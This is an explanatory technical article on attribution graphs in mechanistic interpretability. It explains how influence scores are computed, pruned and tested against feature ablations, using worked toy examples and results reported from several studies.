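# Testing circuits found with attribution graphs: influence scores, activation and interventions

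## Attribution graphs and what a circuit claim asserts

An attribution graph maps the computation a language model uses to produce its next word for a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, which are internal signals that often match a recognisable concept. Weighted arrows between the nodes give the effect of each feature on later features and on the answer. The graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the operations inside it. From a graph, researchers usually make a circuit claim, which states that a few of its features, connected in a particular way, produce the behaviour. They then test the claim by changing one or more of those features in the model and comparing the response with the graph.

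Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the method at Anthropic and applied it to a small 18-layer research model and the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for models whose weights are public. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the library, which handles models of up to 14 billion parameters and needs only one prompt to produce a graph. This makes a graph easy to generate, but deciding what it establishes is harder and depends on how it was produced.

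### Features and transcoders

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Most layers have two parts. Attention carries information from one token's position to another's, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running vector at each position that supplies the input to later layers. After the last layer, the model gives every token that could come next a score, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

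The MLP's neurons are poor units for an explanation because one neuron commonly responds to many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network that rewrites the activity at a given place in the model as a sum of a few features from a very long list. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that is active on few inputs, and its activation is how strongly it is present at one token of one prompt. The largest such network that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at an average token. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that nothing in this kind of training rewards readability. A person or another model names a feature afterwards by looking through the texts on which it is most active.

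A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that reproduces the activity it takes as input. A transcoder instead takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders trained on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and uses them to study a circuit in GPT2-small, an early language model. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines the pattern in the residual stream that the feature responds to, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the MLP's output in proportion to its activation. The activation equals the match between the encoder vector and the stream if that match exceeds a threshold, and is zero otherwise.

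Ameisen and colleagues prefer cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and each later layer. Models often amplify the same signal over many layers, and one cross-layer feature can replace a chain of near-duplicate features. For one example prompt, the average path from input to answer in the graph was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

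### The local replacement model

Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. On test prompts that the 18-layer model got right without being very confident, the best replacement model had the same top next token only half of the time, and its errors compound from layer to layer. To explain one prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model with two corrections. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors (numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream) at their values in the original model on that prompt.

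With these corrections, every activation and every logit equals the original model's. The match holds only on the given input, because the added errors are specific to it (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). It also doesn't show that the transcoder is accurate. A cross-layer transcoder only approximates the MLPs, and the error terms make up whatever it misses (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A transcoder that captured nothing would match just as perfectly, with the whole MLP output in the errors.

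Freezing attention makes the arrows well defined. An attention head computes how much each position should draw on each other position, then copies information between positions using those weights. The copying is linear, but the weights depend nonlinearly on the residual stream. If the weights could change, the effect of one feature on another would depend on the activations of all the other features, and no single number could describe it. Normalisation causes the same problem. Once both are fixed, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold.

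As a result, the graph omits why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out how the model finds the right place to copy from, which is by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". They write that in some cases this omission makes the graphs essentially useless. Newer graphs include some of the missing information. Neuronpedia, an online platform for this kind of work, now supports a version from the group OpenMOSS with separate nodes for attention.

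The differences that researchers add back appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node has no interpretation. It has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nothing in the local replacement model produces it. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a deliberately garbled request for malware, and in the graph for that prompt, almost all the nodes at the garbled tokens were error nodes. Ameisen's team could see the features related to refusal but could not trace where they came from.

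### Nodes and edges

The finished graph has nodes for active features (one for each token position at which the feature is active), for the input tokens, for the errors and for the most likely output logits. The weight of an edge from a source feature S to a target T is

edge weight (S → T) = activation of S × linear effect of S on T

where the linear effect is the amount that one unit of S adds to T's input. To calculate it, one follows S's decoder vectors through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads and measures how well the result matches T's encoder vector. Paths that run through other features do not count towards this edge, because they have edges of their own. Input tokens and error nodes have no activation, so for them the weight is simply the effect of their whole vector.

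The weights of a feature's incoming edges add up to its entire input before the threshold. Suppose feature A has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to feature B's input. The edge from A to B then has a weight of 2. If the weights of B's other incoming edges add up to 3, B's input is 5.

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. Researchers prune the graph with an influence score, which estimates how much each node contributes to the output through all direct and indirect paths. They then group features that play the same role into supernodes. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters here, so the three form one supernode. This supernode excites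 features that promote an initial "D", and these in turn raise the logit of "DAG".

### Five parts of a circuit claim

The last two sentences make a small circuit claim about the "Digital" features (A) and the features that promote a "D" (B). The claim has five parts, and each can be false while others are true.

1. *A matters to the output.* If A were weaker, the logit of "DAG" would change.
2. *A acts on B.* If A were weaker, B's activation would change.
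3. *A's effect on the output passes through B.* This does not follow from the two parts above. In the acronym graph every word's features also have a direct edge to the logit, so A could excite B and still exert most of its effect without B.
4. *The labels on A and B are right.* While studying addition, Ameisen's team at first took a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to be a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The arrows were the same under either name, but the explanation was not.
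5. *The listed parts account for the behaviour.* Other features, the error nodes or attention may do much of the work. Inactive features may matter too, and by default the graph does not contain them. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that features for familiar names suppress, and their silence is part of why the model answers.

Published diagrams seldom support the fifth part. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams reproduce, because the diagrams leave out "boring" but necessary features such as those for "this is a math problem". More generally, Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

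Their survey also proposes five dimensions for evaluating interpretability work: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Completeness corresponds closely to the fifth part of a claim, and causal validity relates to the first. Stability applies to every part, and requires that the finding hold under a new random seed or a paraphrase of the prompt. It is especially important here because an attribution graph covers one prompt, so a claim about how a model forms acronyms in general goes beyond any single graph.

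### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence for a circuit claim comes in three kinds. Observational evidence is a record of when a feature is active across many prompts. Attributional evidence consists of the edges, paths and influence scores calculated inside the local replacement model. Interventional evidence is a measurement of what the original model does after someone changes one of its features.

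Evidence from activation and evidence from interventions can conflict. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the prompt asks for the colour of grass. Two features with similar "green" profiles are active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other does not change it. This difference was not apparent from the texts on which the two features are most active.

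Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues as a case in which an intervention confirmed a graph. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and the graph contains an intermediate "Texas" feature. Lindsey's team suppressed that feature and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld regard the graph alone as a hypothesis, which the intervention turned into a finding. Their reservation, which applies to every test of this kind, is that the answer comes from the original model but the feature the researchers changed belongs to the transcoder.

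### Why "correlational" is inexact

An edge weight in an attribution graph is the exact direct effect of one feature on the input of another in the local replacement model. In the example with numbers, removing A from that model lowers B's input by 2, with no statistical estimate involved. So although the graph is drawn without changing anything in the original model, the term "correlational" fits only the observational evidence and misidentifies the weakness of the graph.

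Inferences from the local replacement model to the original model can be wrong. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. Olah trained a transcoder on it with data in which one list, three ones followed by zeros, kept recurring. The transcoder learned a feature for that whole list. Its output was correct, but inside it each of the three numbers contributed to the outputs for the other two, which never happens in the original. A graph through this transcoder would contain effects that are exact in the transcoder but absent from the original network.

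The missing property is mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the replacement responds to changes as the original does. Good reconstruction does not guarantee it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore distinguishes how well a transcoder reproduces each MLP from how well the whole replacement model behaves, and includes the requirement that perturbing the replacement have the same effect as perturbing the original. Cross-layer transcoders carry an additional risk because they shorten chains of features that may be real. On an analogy about capitals, a graph with ordinary transcoders contained a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into the first layer.

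A local slope may also fail to predict the effect of a finite change. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but departs from it further away. Thresholds alone can cause this. Suppose B's threshold is 1 and its other inputs add up to 0.5 instead of 3, so that its total input is 2.5. Removing A leaves 0.5, so B switches off and its activation falls by 2.5, although the edge weighs only 2. The original model's MLPs also respond nonlinearly. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reports the same limit for sparse autoencoders, even though it takes its slopes from the original model. The slope gives an intervention's first-order effect, but the effect of a finite intervention also depends on how the slope changes along the way. Setting a feature to zero, or to a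 negative value several times its natural strength, can be a large step.

### What changing A could show

Suppose that in a graph, feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the logit of token X. A researcher inhibits A in the original model, and X becomes less likely.

That result supports the first part of the claim, that A matters to the output on this prompt, but it doesn't show how A affects X. A might raise X directly, or through a feature that the researcher left out of the diagram, without B and C contributing. So the researcher also records B and finds that it has fallen. This is weak evidence for the arrow from A to B because, as Ameisen and colleagues warn, the intervention is nearly forced to produce the fall when attention is frozen. The change to A's decoder vectors reaches B's encoder vector through the same fixed weights from which the edge was calculated,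 so the effect on B comes, in their words, "for free". The knock-on effects on C and X are more informative, because the original model's own MLPs have to carry the change forward.

Even if B, C and X all fall, A may be acting on each of them separately. Testing whether the effect depends on B requires changing A while holding B at its original value. None of these measurements tests whether "Digital" is the right name for A, or how much of X's probability the chain explains. If X had not changed, A might be irrelevant, the change to A might have been too weak, or another path might have compensated.

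## How the influence score is calculated and what it leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs using an influence score, which combines all the routes from a node to the output into one number, even though those routes can have opposing effects. Researchers choosing features to test usually start with the highest-scoring ones, so it matters what a high score means.

### From edge weights to a score

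The calculation has four steps.

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value, so that −2 and +2 both count as 2.
2. For each node, divide the weights of the incoming edges by their total. They now add up to 1, and each is the source's share of the node's input. Put these shares in a matrix A, where row j, column i holds the share of node j's input that comes from node i.
3. Add up the paths of every length between each pair of nodes. This gives a second matrix, B.
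4. Take the rows of B that belong to the output logits and average them, weighting each row by the probability of its token. The entry for a node in this average is its influence score.

The third step uses a standard fact about matrices. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. *SCAN* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to edit a model's knowledge, builds the sum up from short paths: A itself contains the paths of one step, A² those of two steps, and A³ those of three. Adding all the powers gives

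B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. *SCAN* states this closed form for a matrix whose norm is below 1, a condition that stops an endless sum from growing without limit. An attribution graph doesn't need the condition. Its edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so no path can go on forever and the sum stops by itself. In *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post that rebuilds the method in a toy network of eight layers, the eighth power of A was exactly zero.

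A node's influence score is also the probability that a random walk backwards through the graph from an output logit passes through that node. At each step, the walk follows one incoming edge, chosen with probability equal to that edge's share. One walk passes through several nodes, so the scores in a graph add up to more than 1.

Every such walk ends at an input token or an error node, because nothing leads into those. The proportion ending at error nodes measures how much of the graph starts from something nobody can interpret. *One Nonlinearity Left* cites figures from Ameisen and colleagues on the opposite proportion, the share of paths that run from a token to the answer entirely through features. Weighted by strength, these paths made up 61% of the total with cross-layer transcoders and 37% with ordinary transcoders.

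### An example with three features

Feature P has an activation of 10 and feature Q an activation of 2. Both act on feature R, and P and R act on the output logit L. The edge weights are

P → R: −2  Q → R: +6  P → L: +2  R → L: +4

There are no biases or other inputs, and R is active whenever its input is above zero. R's activation is therefore −2 + 6 = 4, and L is 2 + 4 = 6.

At R, the absolute weights are 2 and 6, so P's share is 0.25 and Q's is 0.75. At L they are 2 and 4, which gives P a share of 1/3 and R a share of 2/3. L is the only output, so its row of B gives the scores directly:

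influence of P = 1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2
influence of Q = 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2
influence of R = 2/3

P reaches L by two paths, one direct and one through R, and the score adds them.

Setting P's activation to zero removes the 2 that L received from P directly. It also removes P's inhibition of R, so R rises from 4 to 6. Each unit of R adds 1 to L, so R's contribution also rises from 4 to 6, and L stays at 6. Removing Q instead leaves R with an input of −2, so R switches off and L falls to the 2 that P supplies.

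| Feature | Activation | Direct edge to L | Influence | L after removing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 6 (no change) |
| Q | 2 | none | 0.50 | 2 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 2 |

Activation and direct edge weight both rank P above Q, and influence ranks them equally, but removing Q has a far larger effect than removing P. This mismatch arises within the local replacement model, so it would remain even if the transcoder copied the original model perfectly. On real prompts, influence predicts the effect of ablation better than activation or direct edge weight does, but it fails on features like P.

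### The multiplication order in the published pseudocode

The pseudocode for the score in *Circuit Tracing* gives the wrong answer. According to a comment in the code, row j, column i of the matrix holds the weight from i to j. This is the layout described above, and the code correctly makes each row add up to 1. But it then multiplies B by the vector of logit weights with B on the left. For each node, that product adds up the logits' influence on the node instead of the node's influence on the logits. Logits have no outgoing edges, so every node scores zero. In the example, the code would use the column of B for L, which is all zeros, instead of the row for L, which contains 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3.

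The remedy is to put the logit weights on the left (or to transpose B first):

scores = logit weights × B

Storing the matrix with rows as sources doesn't fix the code by itself, because making each row add up to 1 then normalises a node's outgoing edges instead of its incoming ones. All paths in the example end at L, so P, Q and R would each score 1.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies circuit tracing to image generators and uses this second layout consistently. It puts sources in rows, normalises the columns, and takes a node's influence from the target's column of B. With that layout, the weights do belong on the right. The published pseudocode probably mixes the two conventions.

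The error does not appear to affect the circuit-tracer library. Hanna and colleagues set it to keep at most 7,500 feature nodes, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which uses the library, selects those nodes by influence. If every score were zero, the nodes could not be ranked. The library's influence calculation is in `graph.py`. The three-feature graph is a quick test of that or any other implementation. The correct scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.67. Zeros mean the multiplication order is wrong, and ones mean the code has normalised outgoing edges.

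### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph in two passes, first nodes and then edges. They sort the nodes by influence and keep the highest until these account for about 80% of the total. They then recalculate the shares among the remaining nodes and score each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. For an edge into a logit, they use the token's probability instead of the target's influence. They keep the highest-scoring edges until these account for about 98% of the total.

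Pruning typically keeps one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges, though the pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the two thresholds arbitrary. They chose the values by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret.

Lowering the node threshold removes nodes quickly. *One Nonlinearity Left* cites a graph that shrank from 236 nodes to 55 when the threshold was lowered from 95% to 80%. The graph's completeness, roughly the proportion of influence that flows through features rather than error nodes, fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

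Mazur and colleagues also measured the gap between a feature's input and the sum of its incoming edge weights. Before pruning, the sums for image features were off by 7.9% on average, because the procedure already drops very small edges. After pruning with the same 80% and 98% thresholds, they were off by 12.4%. The team applies the thresholds to image features and text features separately, because a single ranking could delete whole layers of one kind of feature. They never prune error nodes.

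A circuit that keeps 80% of the influence does not necessarily keep 80% of the answer's logit. In the example, R holds 40% of the total influence, and P and Q hold 30% each. Removing either P or Q leaves 70% of the influence, but the logit is still 6 without P and only 2 without Q.

Edge pruning can also remove the connection that explains a result. The edge from P to R has the lowest edge score of the four, at 10% of the total. The usual 98% threshold keeps it, but a 90% threshold would remove it. The graph would then show P only as a feature that raises L, which doesn't explain why removing P has no effect.

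For long prompts, researchers can also use influence to choose which parts of the graph to compute. Ameisen and colleagues can start from the logits and repeatedly compute the incoming edges of the nodes with the highest provisional influence. They treat a node they have not reached as an error node, so a backward walk stops there. Paths through that node don't count towards the scores of features in earlier layers, so those scores are lower bounds in an unfinished graph.

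### How activation enters the score

Activation enters the formula only as one of the two factors in an edge weight. P has a large activation but weak connections. Each unit of P lowers R's input by 0.2 and raises L by 0.2. Q has a small activation, but each unit of Q raises R's input by 3, which is 15 times the size of P's effect. The two features end up with the same influence.

A feature with an activation of 10 and an effect of 0.2 per unit has an edge weight of 2, and so does a feature with an activation of 0.5 and an effect of 4 per unit. If both act on the same targets with these weights, their influence scores are identical. The difference matters when a researcher later sets a feature to a chosen strength, because adding one unit to the second feature has 20 times the effect.

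Combining activation and connection in this way has an advantage over ranking by activation alone, because the scale of an activation is partly arbitrary. Halving a feature's activations and doubling its decoder vectors would leave the transcoder's output unchanged. The feature would appear half as active, but its outgoing edge weights and influence would stay the same.

Researchers limit this freedom during training. Ameisen and colleagues train their cross-layer transcoders with a penalty that depends on activation multiplied by the size of the decoder vectors, so shrinking one and enlarging the other to match does not reduce the penalty. Mazur and colleagues rescale each decoder vector to length 1 after every training step. Even with a common scale, a strongly active feature may write in a direction that later features hardly respond to.

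### Sign and cancellation

The calculation first takes the absolute value of every edge weight, so a feature that promotes the answer and one that suppresses it can have equal scores. If the edge from P to L in the example were −2 instead of +2, L would be 2 instead of 6, but the absolute weights and the scores would be the same. Removing P would then raise L from 2 to 6, because L would gain 2 from the missing direct edge and 2 from the stronger R. Removing a feature with an influence of 0.5 can therefore leave the logit unchanged or triple it.

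Ignoring signs also hides cancellation between paths. In the original example, P adds 2 to L directly and subtracts 2 through R. The signed effects sum to zero, which correctly predicts that removing P leaves L unchanged. The influence score instead adds 1/3 and 1/6 to get 1/2.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues against replacing signed contributions with their magnitudes. When effects are linear, contributions along different paths add up, even if the paths share edges, so there is no double counting to correct. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) warns of a related problem with ranking individual model weights by absolute attribution, which can select connections whose effects oppose each other.

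Absolute values still make sense for pruning, because P affects both R and L and a map of the computation should include it. A signed score of zero would remove P from the graph, and readers would not learn that it inhibits R. Signed shares can also become very large. If a node receives +100 from one feature and −99 from another, its total input is 1, so the two shares would be 100 and −99. Absolute values keep every share between 0 and 1. The score is well suited to choosing which nodes to draw, but it is misleading as a prediction of what removing a node will do.

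Papers also define influence differently. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines it as a feature's signed contribution to the target logit and ranks features by its absolute value. It credits the procedure to Ameisen and colleagues, who describe their score as unsigned. P scores zero if one adds the signed paths before taking the absolute value, but ties with Q if one takes absolute values first.

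Merging nodes before calculating influence can also hide cancellation. In an image generator, the same feature may be active at hundreds of positions, and Mazur and colleagues merge these into one node by adding their signed edge weights. A feature that contributes +3 at one position and −3 at another then has an edge of zero and no influence through it, whereas both positions would have counted if they had been kept as separate nodes. They write that this did not seem to be the limiting factor in the graphs they studied.

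### Absolute size and competing answers

Dividing each node's inputs by their total removes information about their absolute size. If the edges into L had weights of 0.02 and 0.04 instead of 2 and 4, the scores would still be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.67, but removing Q would lower the logit by only 0.04, which would hardly change the model's output. The score therefore compares nodes only within one graph, and a feature with an influence of 0.1 on one prompt does not necessarily matter more than a feature with 0.05 on another.

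Averaging over logits also makes the influence score harder to interpret. By default, circuit-tracer includes the smallest set of tokens that covers 95% of the model's next-token probability, up to a maximum of ten. A feature that raises the logits of all these tokens together has high influence but may do little to affect which one the model favors.

Features that help a model choose between two words can carry little of the influence, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives a likely example. The researchers studied sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an". The features for the planned word "accountant" carried only a small share of the influence. According to the paper, much of the rest probably runs through features that recognise the need for an article and promote both forms. To study the choice itself, a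 researcher can use circuit-tracer to trace the difference between the two logits instead.

### Features that switch on or off

A signed sum of paths would fix the prediction for P but not the one for Q. Q adds 6 to R's input, and each unit of R adds 1 to L, so the sum predicts that removing Q will lower L by 6. L actually falls by 4, because R's activation can't go below zero and the last 2 units removed from its input have no effect. Both the signed sum and the influence score are based on the features that are currently active, and removing one may change which others are active.

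Such changes can be common. *One Nonlinearity Left* reports that reversing the sign of one layer 1 feature in a toy network made about 20 of the 96 features in each layer cross their thresholds. Two layers after the change, these crossings accounted for about 95% of the error in the graph's prediction, and the frozen normalisation for about 5%. The network has no attention and the intervention was stronger than removing the feature, so the proportions may differ in a language model.

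Features that are inactive on the prompt get no score, even when another feature keeps them inactive. Suppose the example also has a feature S, which receives an input of −3 from P and +2 from Q, and each unit of S lowers L by 1. S's total input is −1, so it is inactive. When P is removed, S's input rises to 2, S becomes active, and L falls from 6 to 4. P's influence is 0.5 with or without S, because the path from P through S is not in the graph.

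Mazur and colleagues can trace the causes of an inactive feature because they decompose its input rather than its activation. Such a graph with S as its target would show that P was suppressing S. It would still assign S no influence on the answer, because a feature that is inactive on the prompt contributes nothing to later nodes until someone activates it by changing another feature.

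## How well influence predicts the effect of removing a feature

In the three-feature example, P had an influence of 0.5, but removing it left the answer's logit unchanged. Researchers test how often influence scores are misleading in real models by removing many features one at a time and comparing the effect of each removal with that feature's score.

Ameisen and colleagues ran two such tests in March 2025, each on 20 prompts. They do not name the model, but it was probably the 18-layer research model, which they used for their other measurements across many graphs. They kept attention patterns at their original values in their perturbation experiments, so the results leave out any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends.

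### The change in the model's output

In the first test, they ablated every feature and measured how far the output probabilities moved. Their measure was the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability in the intact model and q is its probability after the ablation. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

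The team compared the effect of removing a feature with three possible predictors: the feature's activation, its direct edge weight to the logit, and its influence score. Influence predicted the effect best, followed by direct edge weight and then activation. The team measured agreement using the Pearson correlation (how closely points follow a straight line) between the logarithms of the predictor and the effect. They give the values only in a chart, so the ranking is clearer than the gaps between the predictors.

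The logarithms suit this measure because, when an ablation changes the logits by small amounts, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of those changes. It is about half their variance, with each token weighted by its probability. This relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so it doesn't lower the correlation.

KL divergence has a slope of zero at the point where nothing has changed. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) points out that a gradient-based estimate of the KL effect is therefore always zero, however large the effect really is. Measuring the true effect requires real ablations.

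The divergence has two limitations that matter for a circuit claim. Removing a feature that raises every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities, so the divergence is zero even if the feature's influence is high. The divergence also doesn't show whether removing a feature raises or lowers the answer's probability. If the answer has a probability of 90% and a single alternative has the other 10%, an ablation that lowers the answer to 80% gives a divergence of 0.037, and one that raises it to 96% gives 0.034. By this measure, the two features are almost equally important, although one supports the answer and the other opposes it.

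The result also depends on where in the model the feature is ablated. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers, remove the feature's contribution to the MLP outputs there, and hold those outputs fixed. They call this constrained patching. After that range, the model runs normally.

The team repeated the first test over different ranges because no single range captures the whole effect of a feature. With a short range, the feature's contributions to later layers disappear only if the model's own MLPs stop producing them. A range that reaches the last layer fixes every MLP that could have responded, which leaves little more than the direct effect on the logits.

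### The effect of one feature on another

In the second test, which concerned pairs of features, the team ablated each feature in the graph and recorded the activations of the features downstream of it. The range covered the layer in which the ablated feature is calculated and the next two layers, a choice they call arbitrary. They divided each change by the target's original activation and took the absolute value, because influence has no sign.

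The influence of the first feature on the second had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with this effect, averaged over the 20 prompts. A Spearman correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The three-feature example shows why the team divided by the original activation. P's share of R's input is 0.25 and Q's is 0.75. Removing P raises R from 4 to 6, a relative change of 0.5, and removing Q lowers it from 4 to 0, a relative change of 1. The shares rank the two effects correctly, since Q has both the larger share and the larger effect.

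Some of this agreement follows from how the two numbers are defined. If a source acts on a target directly and no threshold intervenes, the relative change is the edge weight divided by the target's net input, and the share is that weight divided by the sum of all absolute inputs. For any one target, the two numbers differ only by a constant factor, so its direct sources rank in the same order on both.

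Freezing attention also nearly guarantees that predicted and measured direct effects agree. This applies here to every target in the two layers after the source, because constrained patching fixes the MLPs in between. The graph's predictions can more easily be wrong for distant targets, for example when inactive features become active and weaken the effect.

The figure of 0.72 combines near and distant targets, so it doesn't isolate how well the graph predicts knock-on effects. In the team's separate test of the whole replacement model, errors grew from layer to layer, which suggests that agreement is worse for distant targets. For near targets, however, the influence score includes indirect paths that the intervention blocks, which can lower the correlation even when the graph is right.

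Plots for three of the prompts show relatively few pairs with a large influence and no effect, or a small influence and a large effect. Cases like P and L, where two strong paths cancel, are therefore not typical in those graphs.

### What a high correlation permits

Both tests use unsigned quantities, so even a perfect correlation would not show whether removing a given feature makes the answer more or less likely. Removal could make the answer more likely for half of the top features.

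The Spearman correlation can also be high when influence misranks the features that a researcher is most likely to test. Suppose that, of 1,000 features, the ten with the highest influence rank 101st to 110th by actual effect. The features ranked 101st to 110th by influence have the ten largest effects, and every other feature has the same rank on both measures. The Spearman correlation is 0.999, although none of the ten features with the highest influence is among the 100 with the largest effects.

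A score can reach the Spearman correlation that Anthropic found by sorting the pairs only roughly. A score that separated the more important half of the pairs from the less important half, but ordered each half at random, would have a correlation of 0.75. Most features in a graph have very little effect, so separating them from the rest may account for much of the agreement.

Weak features can also lower a correlation. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares attribution scores for tokens with the effects of ablating them in two language models. In ten responses from each model, the correlation was lower when all tokens were included. The paper's explanation is that most tokens have low scores, so noise affects their ranking more. A correlation over all features is therefore not comparable with one over only the strongest features.

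*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) scores the sources behind a model's output and tests those scores in two ways. The first test removes the highest-scoring sources to see whether the score finds the most important ones. The second removes random sets of sources to see whether the sum of their scores predicts the effect. Success on the first matters for choosing features to test, and success on the second would matter for predicting the effect of removing a whole supernode.

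Influence scores are unsuited to adding when one feature acts through another, because the sum counts the same path twice. In the three-feature example, Q and R have scores of 0.50 and 0.67, which add up to 1.17. But removing both features lowers L from 6 to 2, the same as removing R alone, because Q acts on L only through R.

### A test close to the calculation

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, tested edge weights with 36,000 interventions. They trained sparse autoencoders on a model's internal activity averaged over a conversation turn, so that each feature describes the whole turn instead of a single token. They built graphs for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct using these autoencoders and two other designs, one with per-token features and one with both kinds.

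The test used 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. The team tested the 40 edges with the highest weights in each graph. For each edge, they moved the model's activations one unit along the source feature's decoder direction at every token of the source turn and measured the change in the target's input before its threshold.

The sign of the edge matched the sign of the change almost 100% of the time, and in every graph it matched for at least 38 of the 40 edges (95%). Der and colleagues also report, in a chart, substantial correlations between the edge weights and the size of the change. These correlations were weaker for turn-averaged features than for the other two designs, and fell as conversations got longer.

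The test used only the strongest edges, so the agreement could not have come from many negligible ones. However, the measurement closely matches the calculation behind the edge weight. The slope in an edge weight is the change in the target's input per unit of the source, and the intervention measures that change for a push of one unit. Because activations are never negative, the edge weight and the measured effect must have the same sign for turn-averaged features, as long as the slope stays the same throughout the push. Measuring the target before its threshold is applied also removes one source of disagreement.

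Agreement in size is less automatic, because the test pushes every feature by the same amount. Suppose two features in the same turn have activations of 10 and 2, and each raises a target by 0.5 per unit. Their edge weights differ by a factor of five, but the test moves the target by 0.5 in both cases. Weight and effect would therefore correlate imperfectly even if every slope were exact.

The results are good evidence that the slopes hold in the original model for a push of this size. They are weaker evidence about ablation, which moves the model in the opposite direction by an amount that depends on the feature's activation. The test also measures the effect on the target feature but not on the model's answer.

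### Ablations with the rest of the model free to respond

Mazur and colleagues ran a more demanding test on FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator. They used 86 graphs, 51 explaining an image feature and 35 a text feature. In each graph, they selected the 30 features with the most total influence on other features. They ablated each one separately in the original model by subtracting its activation times its decoder vector from the MLP's output at one position. The rest of the model ran unchanged, so attention and normalisation could respond too.

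After ablating each feature, the team measured the change in the input to each of the other 29, which gives 870 ordered pairs per graph. Influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so it is zero for at least half of these pairs. The team discarded pairs whose predicted and actual effects were both practically zero, since these would have raised the correlation without testing the predictions.

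| Graphs | Mean Spearman | Lowest and highest | Mean Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 for image features | 0.68 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 35 for text features | 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.73 | 0.74 |

The Spearman correlation for image features is slightly below Anthropic's 0.72, but it is arguably stronger evidence that influence predicts the effect of removing a feature. Mazur and colleagues included only influential features and let the whole model respond to each removal, so neither a large number of weak features nor fixed attention could have raised the correlation. They also measured each target before applying its threshold, which makes agreement easier, although features between the removed one and the target could still switch on or off.

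The two correlations differ because a few pairs with high influence dominate the Pearson correlation, which here uses the original values instead of logarithms, while the Spearman correlation gives every pair the same weight. The graph predicted the strongest connections fairly well, but among weak and moderate ones, pairs with similar influence could differ in effect by a factor of ten or more.

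The range across graphs matters as much as the mean, because a circuit claim often depends on a single graph. In some graphs, influence ranked the effects of removing features very well, but in others the correlation was only about 0.3. A researcher can't tell in advance from the average which kind of graph they have.

Making the graphs larger helped only a little. On 30 targets, the team tripled the number of features whose inputs they traced, from 500 to 1,500. The mean correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.69, while the pruned graphs doubled in size.

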